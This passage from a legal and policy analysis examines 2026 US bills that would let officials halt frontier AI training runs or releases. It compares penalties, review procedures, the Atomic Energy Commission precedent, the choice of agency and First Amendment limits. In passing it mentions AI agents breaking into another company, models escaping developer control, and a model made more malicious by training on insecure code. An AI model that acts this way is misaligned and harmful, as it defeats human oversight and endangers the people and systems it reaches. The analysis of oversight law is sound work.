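| Order expires unless officials act again | No date | September 6 (45 days after service) |
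| Company goes to court | By October 3 (60 days after the order) | Only after a final order, which could come between September 1 and 6 |

The reporting deadline matters most in a real emergency. Fifteen days is a long time when agents have broken into another company in under three, and a developer could do a good deal more training before the government heard anything. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is much better, but both deadlines start only when the company realizes what has happened, which in July was a week after the attack ended.

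Under the Kill Switch Act, a petition for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and it would count as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could then ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. It would have 60 days to file and could do so sooner, though it might first have to wait for the department's answer. The order would remain in force during the case unless the judges suspended it. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order.

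The FRONTIER Act limits how long an order can last but restricts court review of provisional orders. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow it. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could hear only claims that the emergency section or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional.

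A court could examine a provisional order only after a final order had followed it, a gap the sponsors may not have intended. A secretary could therefore stop a release for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence in court. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar dispute could be over before the order lapsed. The bill does forbid a second provisional order on the same facts, so officials could not keep renewing the halt on those grounds.

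The rules for final orders are stronger. The secretary would have to give the factual basis in writing, and the order would lapse after 90 days unless a new finding supported renewal. At the earlier hearing, the department would have to show the company its evidence and prove that the evidence was adequate. A federal trial court in Washington could set the order aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges ask whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence, and they usually defer to officials on technical questions.

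Every order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to answer a request to lift it within 14 days. After Peach Bottom, GAO criticized the NRC for lacking such criteria. They are even more important in AI, where a company that does not know how to satisfy the government might decide it is better off moving the work abroad.

The best procedure would probably combine the two bills. An order would take effect at once, as in both, and expire quickly, as in the FRONTIER Act. The company could get a first hearing before a judge within days, as the Kill Switch Act might allow. The judge could hold that hearing in private if the evidence would help somebody misuse the model.

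The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop officials from stretching export law or the Defense Production Act for the same purpose, but it would also override any other law that does not expressly refer to the section, including the Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security was unenforceable whenever it rested largely on fear of what the model might do next.

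### What refusal would cost

The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, which sounds enormous. Suppose, though, that a large developer takes in revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion. The fine is then about 11 percent of its daily revenue:

$65 billion ÷ 365 = about $178 million a day

$20 million ÷ $178 million = about 11 percent

If the order shut down a model that brought in most of a large developer's revenue, obeying it could cost far more than the fine, so the company might do better financially to disobey and pay. Switching off the service would save money on electricity and rented chips, which would offset some of the lost revenue, but the company would also lose customers to competitors, perhaps permanently.

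A flat fine is too large for smaller companies. A developer earning $500 million a year, the bill's minimum for coverage, would take in about $1.4 million a day. The maximum daily fine would be nearly 15 times that and would probably bankrupt the company within weeks. The fine would equal the total revenue of a company earning $7.3 billion a year. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue, with a minimum for companies that sell nothing, would treat developers more equally and not weaken as the industry grew.

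The department also could not fine anyone without first giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days. A company that wanted to delay could say that safely shutting down a complicated service was a technical problem, which would be true for some services.

The stronger threat is a court order. The Kill Switch Act would let the attorney general sue for "appropriate relief", which would presumably include an injunction. A company that disobeyed an injunction would be in contempt of court, and a judge could jail the people responsible or keep raising the fines until the company complied. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the court to order compliance once the government showed that somebody had violated an emergency order or was about to. The government would not have to prove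 irreparable harm, as it usually must to get an injunction.

The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day is only about 6 percent of the large developer's revenue. But anyone who willfully broke an order, or told others to, could also go to prison for up to ten years. Prison is probably the most effective penalty in either bill, because an executive can pass a fine on to shareholders but not a prison sentence.

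### Twenty years and the nuclear comparison

Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum prison sentence in their AI bill with the "existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The comparison is only roughly right, because the bill's maximum would be five years shorter than the main minimum sentence for nuclear weapons work. Under section 222 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2272), a person who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without government authority faces at least 25 years in prison and possibly life.

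The same section sets a lower penalty for willfully possessing special nuclear material or a reactor without a license. The maximum is now ten years, up from five in 1954, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The sponsors may have had in mind a separate terrorism law, 18 U.S.C. 832, which does have a 20-year maximum, for willfully taking part in the nuclear weapons program of a foreign terrorist power.

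The reactor offense is the better comparison for most AI work. A developer that trained a model during the pause would be doing without permission something the government expected to allow later, like a company that built a reactor without a license. The FRONTIER Act's ten-year maximum fits this well. Twenty years is easier to defend for someone who knowingly builds a system able to overpower the government. But unlike someone building a bomb, a developer may not know that a model has that ability until training is finished.

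Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution, cancellation of the charter and a permanent end to business. This would deter a large developer more than a daily fine. But courts might find it too severe to use, especially against a company whose main business was search or cloud computing. States grant most American corporate charters, so the law would also have to specify how a federal agency could cancel one.

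### Arguments for and against

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act point out that no federal law requires a developer to be able to shut down its own system. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said in the sponsors' announcement that Congress should confront this before a crisis forces it to. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that reliable controls would help the industry, because companies that could stop their agents would win customers in riskier markets. That may be true of the technical ability to shut a system down, but it applies less clearly to a government power to order a shutdown, which customers could see as another way to lose a service they depended on.

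Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the question was about what companies must be able to do, so it does not show how many voters would trust a cabinet secretary to order a shutdown.

Some people in the industry support the Sanders-Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. The supporters' best argument against a case-by-case power is that officials would have to decide during a race, while every company insisted its own model was safe. A ban decided in advance avoids that pressure, but only if Congress can define what it has banned.

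The most prominent opponent is Trump. WLRN quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That is a fair reason to suspect the executives' motives, since rules can protect large companies from small competitors, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. That is a better argument against a permanent ban than against a temporary order. Congress could make such an order easier to correct by giving the power to issue it an expiry date.

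Neither man gave enough attention to two practical objections. The first is that a shutdown could itself do serious harm if hospitals, banks or power companies relied on the model. The Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consider this when writing the rules on shutdown capability, and to consider having companies prepare backup systems. But an order itself would only have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill should also require officials to weigh the harm from a shutdown before ordering one, unless the danger leaves no time. The second objection is that a company would have a strong reason not to recognize an incident if it knew that reporting one could lead to a shutdown. Lower penalties for companies that report promptly would help, and the Kill Switch Act already makes voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines.

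### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of the four bills had become law by early December 2026, and all will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the weeks after the election. That seems unlikely in so short a time, but House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he will help set the agenda in January. His Republican partner, Nathaniel Moran, will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety.

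The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Lau and colleagues cite a later Politico report that Trahan, also a main sponsor, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

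They disagree mostly about state law, and little about the power to halt. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. Trahan's version would let states keep stricter rules, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. Industry groups want a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist, based on the group's own assumptions, that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This dispute could defeat a halt power even if most members supported it. Supporters could avoid that by moving the emergency section into a separate bill.

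The Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and the election has improved its chances only somewhat. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 representatives. A permanent ban is very unlikely to win that many Republican votes. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has bipartisan sponsors and would require much less, but it has not become law in more than a year.

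The SAFE AI Act may overtake all of these bills. Jacobs, Maloy and Representative Don Beyer of Virginia released an outline of it on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs said it would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger. That wording suggests a risk-based test like the FRONTIER Act's, but with a stricter standard of urgency. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

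The new Congress will therefore probably consider an emergency power in 2027. Trump is most likely to sign a narrow, temporary one with Republican sponsors, since he has resisted wider oversight but has spoken in favor of kill switches. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section, which has time limits, would come closest to this if Congress separated it from the dispute over state law. The Kill Switch Act also has a Republican sponsor, but Congress would need to add an expiry date for its orders and rewrite its trigger and list of actions.

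## Choosing who holds the power and whether it binds the government

Any bill Congress passes has to name the person who decides that an emergency exists. In 1946 Congress gave control of private nuclear work to the same agency that made the country's atomic bombs. A law that copied that arrangement would probably stop private AI developers while leaving the government free to do the same work.

### Five commissioners and three committees

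The U.S. Congress put five civilians in charge of the AEC in 1946. The President chose them with the Senate's consent and named one as chairman. After a two-year start-up period, each new commissioner served for up to five years, with one term ending every year. The President could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a new president could not simply replace all five.

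The armed forces lost control of the bomb project but kept a lot of influence. An officer had to run the AEC's division of military application. A Military Liaison Committee from the War and Navy Departments had a right to know about anything it considered relevant to weapons. If it thought something the AEC did or failed to do interfered with either department's responsibilities, it could complain to the two secretaries, and either of them could take the complaint to the President, whose decision was final.

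Through this appeal, an admiral who thought the AEC was making too few bombs could reach the President, but the Act gave no similar route to anyone who thought it was making too many. The General Advisory Committee's nine civilians advised on scientific matters but had no further power.

Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. In an account of its own work, the committee called itself the only joint committee allowed to recommend bills to Congress (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). Both houses had to send it every bill that was mainly about atomic energy, and the AEC and the Defense Department had to keep it "fully and currently informed" about their nuclear work. Some AEC decisions could not take effect until the committee had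 had 30 or 45 days to review them. From 1963, Congress also had to authorize the AEC's entire budget in advance, and the committee reviewed it first.

No AI committee now under discussion would clearly have such powers. Hindustan Times reports that House Democrats considered creating a select committee on AI if they won the midterms, and that Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a similar committee in the Senate. Select committees can hold useful hearings, but many cannot send bills to the floor.

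### Oversight in secret

The Joint Committee had excellent information, but it was also enthusiastic about the nuclear program it oversaw. It listed the hydrogen bomb and nuclear-powered warships among the projects it had "expedited and supported", and it described its watchdog role partly as ensuring "adequate progress". It did much of its work in closed session, especially in the early years, when most of what the AEC did was secret. Other members of Congress had little way to check what the committee's 18 members told them.

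The people with access to the secrets argued seriously about whether to build the hydrogen bomb, but voters and most scientists had almost no part in the debate. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee recommended against a crash program, and three of the five commissioners also opposed one. The Joint Committee's leaders and the military wanted the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

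Secrecy could have the same effect on AI. If only a few legislators could see the results of a federal AI project, they would hear mostly from the people running it, who would usually want to continue. Congress could reduce this problem by giving cleared GAO auditors access to the project and requiring the government to publish a few figures, such as the computing power federal projects used each year. Outsiders could then see whether the program was growing, but not how to copy it.

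### Promoter and regulator

From 1954 the AEC had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. These jobs conflicted because stricter safety rules could make reactors more expensive, and the AEC was trying to persuade companies to build them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". During the 1960s critics increasingly complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor design and plant location were too weak.

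By 1974, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's job of regulating the industry from its job of promoting it. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The act created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate and the Energy Research and Development Administration to do most of the commission's other work, including weapons work. Both agencies opened on January 19, 1975, and the Energy Research and Development Administration became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

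One advantage of a combined agency is that its regulators can learn from colleagues who build the machines. But the conflict is probably worse for a halt power than it was for ordinary safety rules, because a halt stops growth instead of just making it more expensive. An agency that Congress judges by the industry's growth would hesitate to order one.

The 1974 division also left the weapons program largely outside the control of the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission says Congress created it to focus solely on civilian nuclear activities.

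### The program Congress left running

The Atomic Energy Act's main limit as a model is that Congress never meant it to stop nuclear work. One of the Act's stated purposes was government control of fissionable material to ensure "the broadest possible exploitation of the fields". The section that banned private production also "authorized and directed" the AEC to produce the same material, or have contractors produce it. The President could direct the AEC to deliver it to the armed forces.

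The definitions produced the same result, because the 1946 Act banned production by any "person", a word that included other federal agencies but excluded the AEC. The AEC could therefore build as many plutonium plants as Congress would fund, while the Army would have needed authority to start one.

Figures declassified much later show that the United States had 9 nuclear weapons in 1946 and 31,255 in 1967, when the stockpile peaked. It grew behind the same secrecy that restricted private researchers. The ban on private work did not cause this growth, which had much more to do with the Cold War, but the Act did not limit the number of bombs either.

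### A halt that moves the work

If Congress banned private training runs above a threshold but let a federal agency carry them out for national defense, the agency would need engineers and chips. The developers' staff would be the obvious people to hire, and the agency could rent or requisition chips from the same companies. Within a year, much the same people might be training the next model in much the same data centers, with a government contract and less public information about their work.

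Government control of frontier AI development would reduce some dangers, since criminals could not rent the model and nobody would publish its weights to win customers. But it would not remove the danger of a model escaping its developer's control, which may be the main one. Other dangers might grow, because one government would hold the most capable systems and could use them for surveillance or war with few outsiders watching.

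Supporters of state custody can reasonably reply that a single federal project would at least end the race among American companies. The government also has long experience of guarding dangerous things, and it could stop its own project without paying compensation or waiting for a lawsuit. A federal project would also be easier to bind by treaty, since a government that owns all the relevant work can promise to limit it and then order its employees to comply. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow worked roughly this way.

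The nuclear record supports this only in part. In June 1946, when the American stockpile was tiny and no other country had a bomb, the United States presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed. The first treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles came in 1972, after the American stockpile had passed its peak. Government ownership made the limits easier to carry out, but it also created agencies and contractors that wanted more weapons.

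A treaty also does not require state ownership. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private chemical plants, and Congress passed a law that lets international inspectors into American ones. An AI treaty could cover private developers in the same way. State custody is probably better than letting every company keep racing, but a halt that covered both the government and private companies would be safer than either.

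### A clause for federal projects

Courts normally presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. Sanders and Casar's summary of their ban covers "any person or entity", which could leave room for an argument that a military laboratory is exempt. A drafter should settle the question in plain words, for example:

> While a general halt is in force, no department, agency or laboratory of the United States, and no contractor working for one, may begin or continue work that the halt forbids a private developer to do. No agency may use a halt order against one developer to take over or continue the forbidden work itself.

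A halt order names a particular developer, so without the second sentence the Defense Department could take the halted model and finish training it. The clause should still let officials store and test the model.

Enforcing a halt against the government would be awkward because one federal agency rarely sues another, the President controls both sides of the dispute, and a fine would only move public money from one account to another. A ban on spending would work better. Congress could forbid the use of any federal money for the halted work, much as it required advance approval of the AEC's budget. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided can go to prison.

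A president would almost certainly ask for a way around the clause in case a rival country was about to gain a dangerous lead. Congress could allow a written waiver that expired after 30 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. The two houses could once block nuclear cooperation agreements with allies by a resolution that didn't need the President's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such vetoes are unconstitutional, so Congress should not rely on one here.

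### Four candidates

The 2026 proposals would give power over AI to different parts of the government.

| Holder | Proposal | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | Handles emergencies and cyberattacks already | Less experience of testing advanced models |
| Commerce, with a new under secretary for AI security | FRONTIER Act | Has already restricted a frontier model, using export law | Its general job is to promote American business |
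| Energy | Hawley-Blumenthal bill and ATOMIC Act, for testing | National laboratories with cleared scientists and very large computers | Makes nuclear weapons and develops AI of its own |
| A new agency | Khanna's proposal and the Sanders-Casar bill | Could have regulation as its only job | Would take time to set up |

Commerce would be the quickest choice, but it has much the same conflict as the AEC. Energy has the best scientists for the job but a different conflict, because it develops its own AI and would have to decide when AI development was too dangerous. Homeland Security has less reason than either to want the industry to grow, so it is probably the best existing department to issue orders, provided that Energy's laboratories do the testing.

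A new agency would be better in the long run, and Congress has previously avoided the delay that is the usual objection to creating one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened 100 days after Ford signed the law creating it because it took over staff and rules from the Atomic Energy Commission. A new AI regulator could likewise take over the government's existing AI testers, and Homeland Security could hold the emergency power until the regulator was ready.

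Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic make the best-developed case for a single regulator. In The National Interest, they argue that a country facing a powerful rival and a disruptive technology needs clear, centralized rules so that companies can build the products American leadership depends on. Their model is the AEC under the 1954 Act.

They are right that divided power would cause trouble. A developer could receive conflicting orders from two departments, or play one against the other while a training run continued. But their example is an agency that Congress broke up 20 years later because it was trying both to regulate an industry and to help it grow. They also want regulation to mainly aim to encourage commercial development, which would give an AI regulator the same two jobs. Congress could keep the single regulator and leave promotion to another agency, as it did in 1974.

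### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has chosen a coordinating body that can recommend changes but is not a regulator. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the force's other leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

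Trump gave it the task of keeping the United States ahead in AI and also of protecting the interests of Americans. The AEC had the same combination of tasks, and Clayton has been clear that staying ahead comes first. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) also quotes him arguing that being first would help the country deal with the risks. That could be true of some risks, such as a rival's cyberattacks, but it is a poor argument about a model that its own developer cannot control, since the first country to build one would be the first to face the problem.

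The group had 120 days to report, so its deadline would be in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Its charter requires it to review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and that review could be valuable. But the group is to identify ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", and those do not clearly include a power to stop a domestic training run. Much of the work is also more likely to be secret because an intelligence chief is in charge.

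A statute that bans "superintelligence" should include its own definition of the word. On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to develop a proposed federal definition of the term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. A statute that relied on the government's definition could ban all AI or very little of it.

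### The President's power to dismiss

Congress can no longer count on being able to protect an AI commissioner from dismissal as it protected the five AEC commissioners. In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the same words as in the 1946 Act. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

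The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it for him. It said an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a law "against private parties". A halt order carries out a law in this way. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) reports that the dissenting justices listed the NRC among the agencies whose protection against dismissal is now in doubt. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI agency would have no such history.

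The ruling makes little difference to the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act, because a president could always fire a cabinet secretary. It mostly weakens the case for a commission, because a president could now dismiss commissioners for stopping a company he favored or for refusing to stop one he disliked. A commission would still have some value, since several people would have to vote and members could dissent publicly. But National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) warns that limits on how many members may come from one party are also now uncertain.

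Congress could still require a quorum of commissioners, or more than a bare majority to act, and the Senate could refuse to confirm nominees it distrusted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Quorum and supermajority rules make it harder for an agency to act, so they are risky for an emergency power. A president who opposed a halt could fire enough commissioners to prevent a quorum. It would be safer to let one official issue a short-term first order and apply the stricter voting rules only to its renewal.

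None of this can make an unwilling president order a halt. Congress can get around this only by changing what happens when nobody acts. Under an emergency power, work continues until an official stops it. Licensing would instead prevent work from starting until an official approved it. A president could still press the regulator to approve everything, but each approval would be a formal decision with written reasons, and opponents might be able to challenge it in court.

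The ruling is also a reason to give the halt power an expiry date. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that a president would probably veto any bill to take power away from agencies he now controls, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to reclaim it. If the halt power expired after, say, five years, a president who wanted to keep it would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

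## Whether the courts would uphold the statute

The courts would probably uphold a well-drafted order to stop a training run and strike down a general ban on publishing AI research. Their ruling on a ban on releasing model weights is harder to predict, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects software, let alone weights.

The speech objection weakens as the restricted activity gets further from one person telling another something. Publishing a paper is close to that, because the author wants people to read it. Releasing model weights is further away, because the weights are a file that people can't read but can run if they have enough chips. A training run is further still, because the company isn't yet communicating anything to anyone.

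| Measure | What the government would probably have to prove |
|---|---|
| Ban on publishing research | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Ban on releasing weights | The ban serves an important interest and fits it fairly closely, or more than this if judges think it targets what the model says |
| Order to stop training | The statute allows the order and the evidence reasonably supports it |

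A developer could also sue on grounds other than free speech. It might claim that Congress never gave officials the power they used, that the government owed it compensation, or that it had no fair chance to answer the evidence.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the government required a license to export strong encryption software, and it treated posting the software on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a license to export the program, an academic paper about it, or even his instructions in plain English. He sued in February 1995.

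The Ninth Circuit case *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) concerned the regulation of source code, the text that a programmer writes and a computer then translates into instructions it can run. The government argued that it was regulating what source code makes a computer do, not the ideas in it. Two of the three appeals judges rejected this argument, finding that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

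The majority also objected to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that hardly limited them. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The majority held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and so closer to conduct than to speech.

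On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the three-judge opinion, the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that opinion in an order published as the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government then loosened its rules before the rehearing took place. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the case went back to the trial court in April 2000 and that Bernstein lost in July 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the new rules harmed him. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, reported that a government lawyer had told the court the government would not enforce several parts of those rules.

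The court withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein*, although Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case. The difference matters to anyone who cites *Bernstein*, because a withdrawn opinion binds no court, even in California, where most of the large AI developers are. The government had again avoided a final appellate ruling, as it did when it dropped the *Progressive* case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but said that an electronic copy would need a license if it contained the programs. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back to the trial court to consider them as the government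 had since loosened them.

The Sixth Circuit said that courts should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule would reduce them directly. An AI regulator could meet that standard with reliable test results, but not with a general prediction of harm.

Neither encryption case would control a challenge to the main halt bills, because both bills send such challenges to federal courts in Washington, D.C. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the appeals court there upheld a ban on tools for breaking copy protection. Mark and Scher quote the court's explanation that expression in code "is not the statute's target". The government could make the same argument for a rule aimed at what a model can do.

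### A ban on publishing research

Mark and Scher forecast that courts would treat the classification of AI research as a "classic" prior restraint, which forbids a publication outright. Such a restraint has to meet the Pentagon Papers standard of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They expect courts to treat licensing as an "administrative" restraint, which makes people get permission first and which the government can defend by building in safeguards.

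If a researcher faces prison for publishing before an official clears her paper, she will probably stay silent without any court order, and a judge would very likely see the rule as a restraint. A drafter therefore can't safely rely on the argument that classifying research is not itself a restraint until the government enforces it. That argument cites the Pentagon Papers, which were already classified when the newspapers got them. The constitutional problem arose when officials asked a court to stop publication.

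The optimizer that halves the computation needed for training shows how hard the standard would be to meet. Before a paper about it could lead to a catastrophe, another developer would have to read the paper, make the optimizer work at a larger scale, train a model for months, and misuse the model or lose control of it. Each step depends on somebody else's decision, so a judge could believe that the danger was serious and still find that the damage was neither direct nor immediate. The *Bernstein* majority thought that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

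Mark and Scher think research in a commercial setting might get less protection than university research. This seems doubtful for a scientific paper. Courts usually give less protection to speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, but a company scientist explaining a training method is not selling the reader anything. Mark and Scher also suggest that Congress write provisions into the statute to justify the restraint. Findings would help, but the Supreme Court said in *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978) that a legislature's findings cannot settle a First Amendment question for the courts.

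A very narrow ban on publication might survive. Suppose a paper contains working instructions for shutting down a particular power grid, and the operator needs two weeks to repair the flaw. Publication could cause harm within hours, and a two-week delay would prevent it. Such instructions are much closer to the sailing date of a troopship than an optimizer is. The government also has more power over people who have agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, so Congress could probably require such promises from researchers who receive classified government information.

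### A ban on releasing weights

Mark and Scher predict that the First Amendment protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights. Engineers write algorithms as text, discuss them and teach them, while nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one. Because the weights are instructions to a machine, Mark and Scher compare them to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect.

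In a footnote to its *Bernstein* opinion, which was later withdrawn, the court expressed "no opinion" on object code because Snuffle did not involve any. The comparison with object code may still be sound, but *Bernstein* does not support it.

There is also a good argument that the First Amendment protects model weights. A digital film is a string of numbers that nobody can read, and its only direct use is to control a machine, but it is plainly speech because the machine turns it into something people watch. A model's weights likewise produce text when somebody runs them, and Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to protect that text as the user's speech. The public also has a right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign political mail, without asking whether its senders had rights of their own.

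The government would reply that a film's makers chose its message, whereas a developer does not know most of what its model will write. The same weights might produce a poem for one user and an attack on a hospital's computers for another. The distinction is fair, though it applies better to software agents than to chatbots. A court could also avoid the question by assuming that weights are partly speech and upholding the ban anyway.

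The level of scrutiny would then depend largely on why the government wanted the ban. If a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule written narrowly to serve it. If the reason has nothing to do with the message, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that fits it reasonably well but need not be the least restrictive one possible. A ban on weights that can run a cyberattack without human help looks content-neutral. A ban on weights that can explain how to make a virus is harder to classify, because the danger lies in the content of the model's output.

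Developers could also argue that safety tests shape a model's opinions. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it more malicious on unrelated subjects. Requiring a developer to change a model's dangerous abilities might therefore also change what the model says about politics. Congress could reduce this risk by letting officials test only for listed dangers and forbidding them to judge a model's views.

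Mark and Scher think a ban could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. The Court did not require proof that an attack was imminent, so *Holder* shows that the government can act on a risk before it becomes certain. But that ban applied to people working with known terrorist groups and did not cover independent advocacy. A developer that publishes model weights gives them to everybody, and most people who download them are harmless.

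*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) may help the government more. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app, which about 170 million Americans used, or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it unanimously. It accepted Congress's prediction that China might misuse American users' data. Under the same approach, a ban on releasing the weights of a model that had failed a test for a listed danger would have a good chance of being upheld, much better than a ban on all open weights.

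If officials have to approve each release, Mark and Scher recommend the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. Officials would have clear standards and a short, fixed deadline, the developer would get a quick decision from a judge, and the government would have to prove its case. Courts do not require these steps for content-neutral permits, such as those for events in a park, but they might not treat a license to release model weights as content-neutral.

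The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders are legally vulnerable because no court could examine the evidence while they were in force. Courts might accept that for an order against a training run, but they could refuse to uphold the same power when it is used to stop the publication of weights.

### An order to stop a training run

A training run is the easiest of the three to treat as conduct rather than speech. The company is running machines in a building, and an order to stop prevents it from making something, much as a refused permit prevents a builder from putting up a factory. The majority in *Bernstein* accepted that a general building-permit law raises little danger of censorship, even though a hostile official could use it to delay a newspaper's printing plant.

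A developer's best precedent against the statute is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large papers paid. The Court objected that the state had singled out the press, and a handful of publishers within it. A compute threshold also falls on a handful of companies, and a language model needs computation roughly as a newspaper needs ink.

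But Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing every business. The danger from a frontier model comes from the large training run itself, so the law has a reason to apply only to companies that carry one out. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution, and it did not treat the closure as a restriction on books. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny to a halt order, preventing a large cyberattack would easily count as an important interest.

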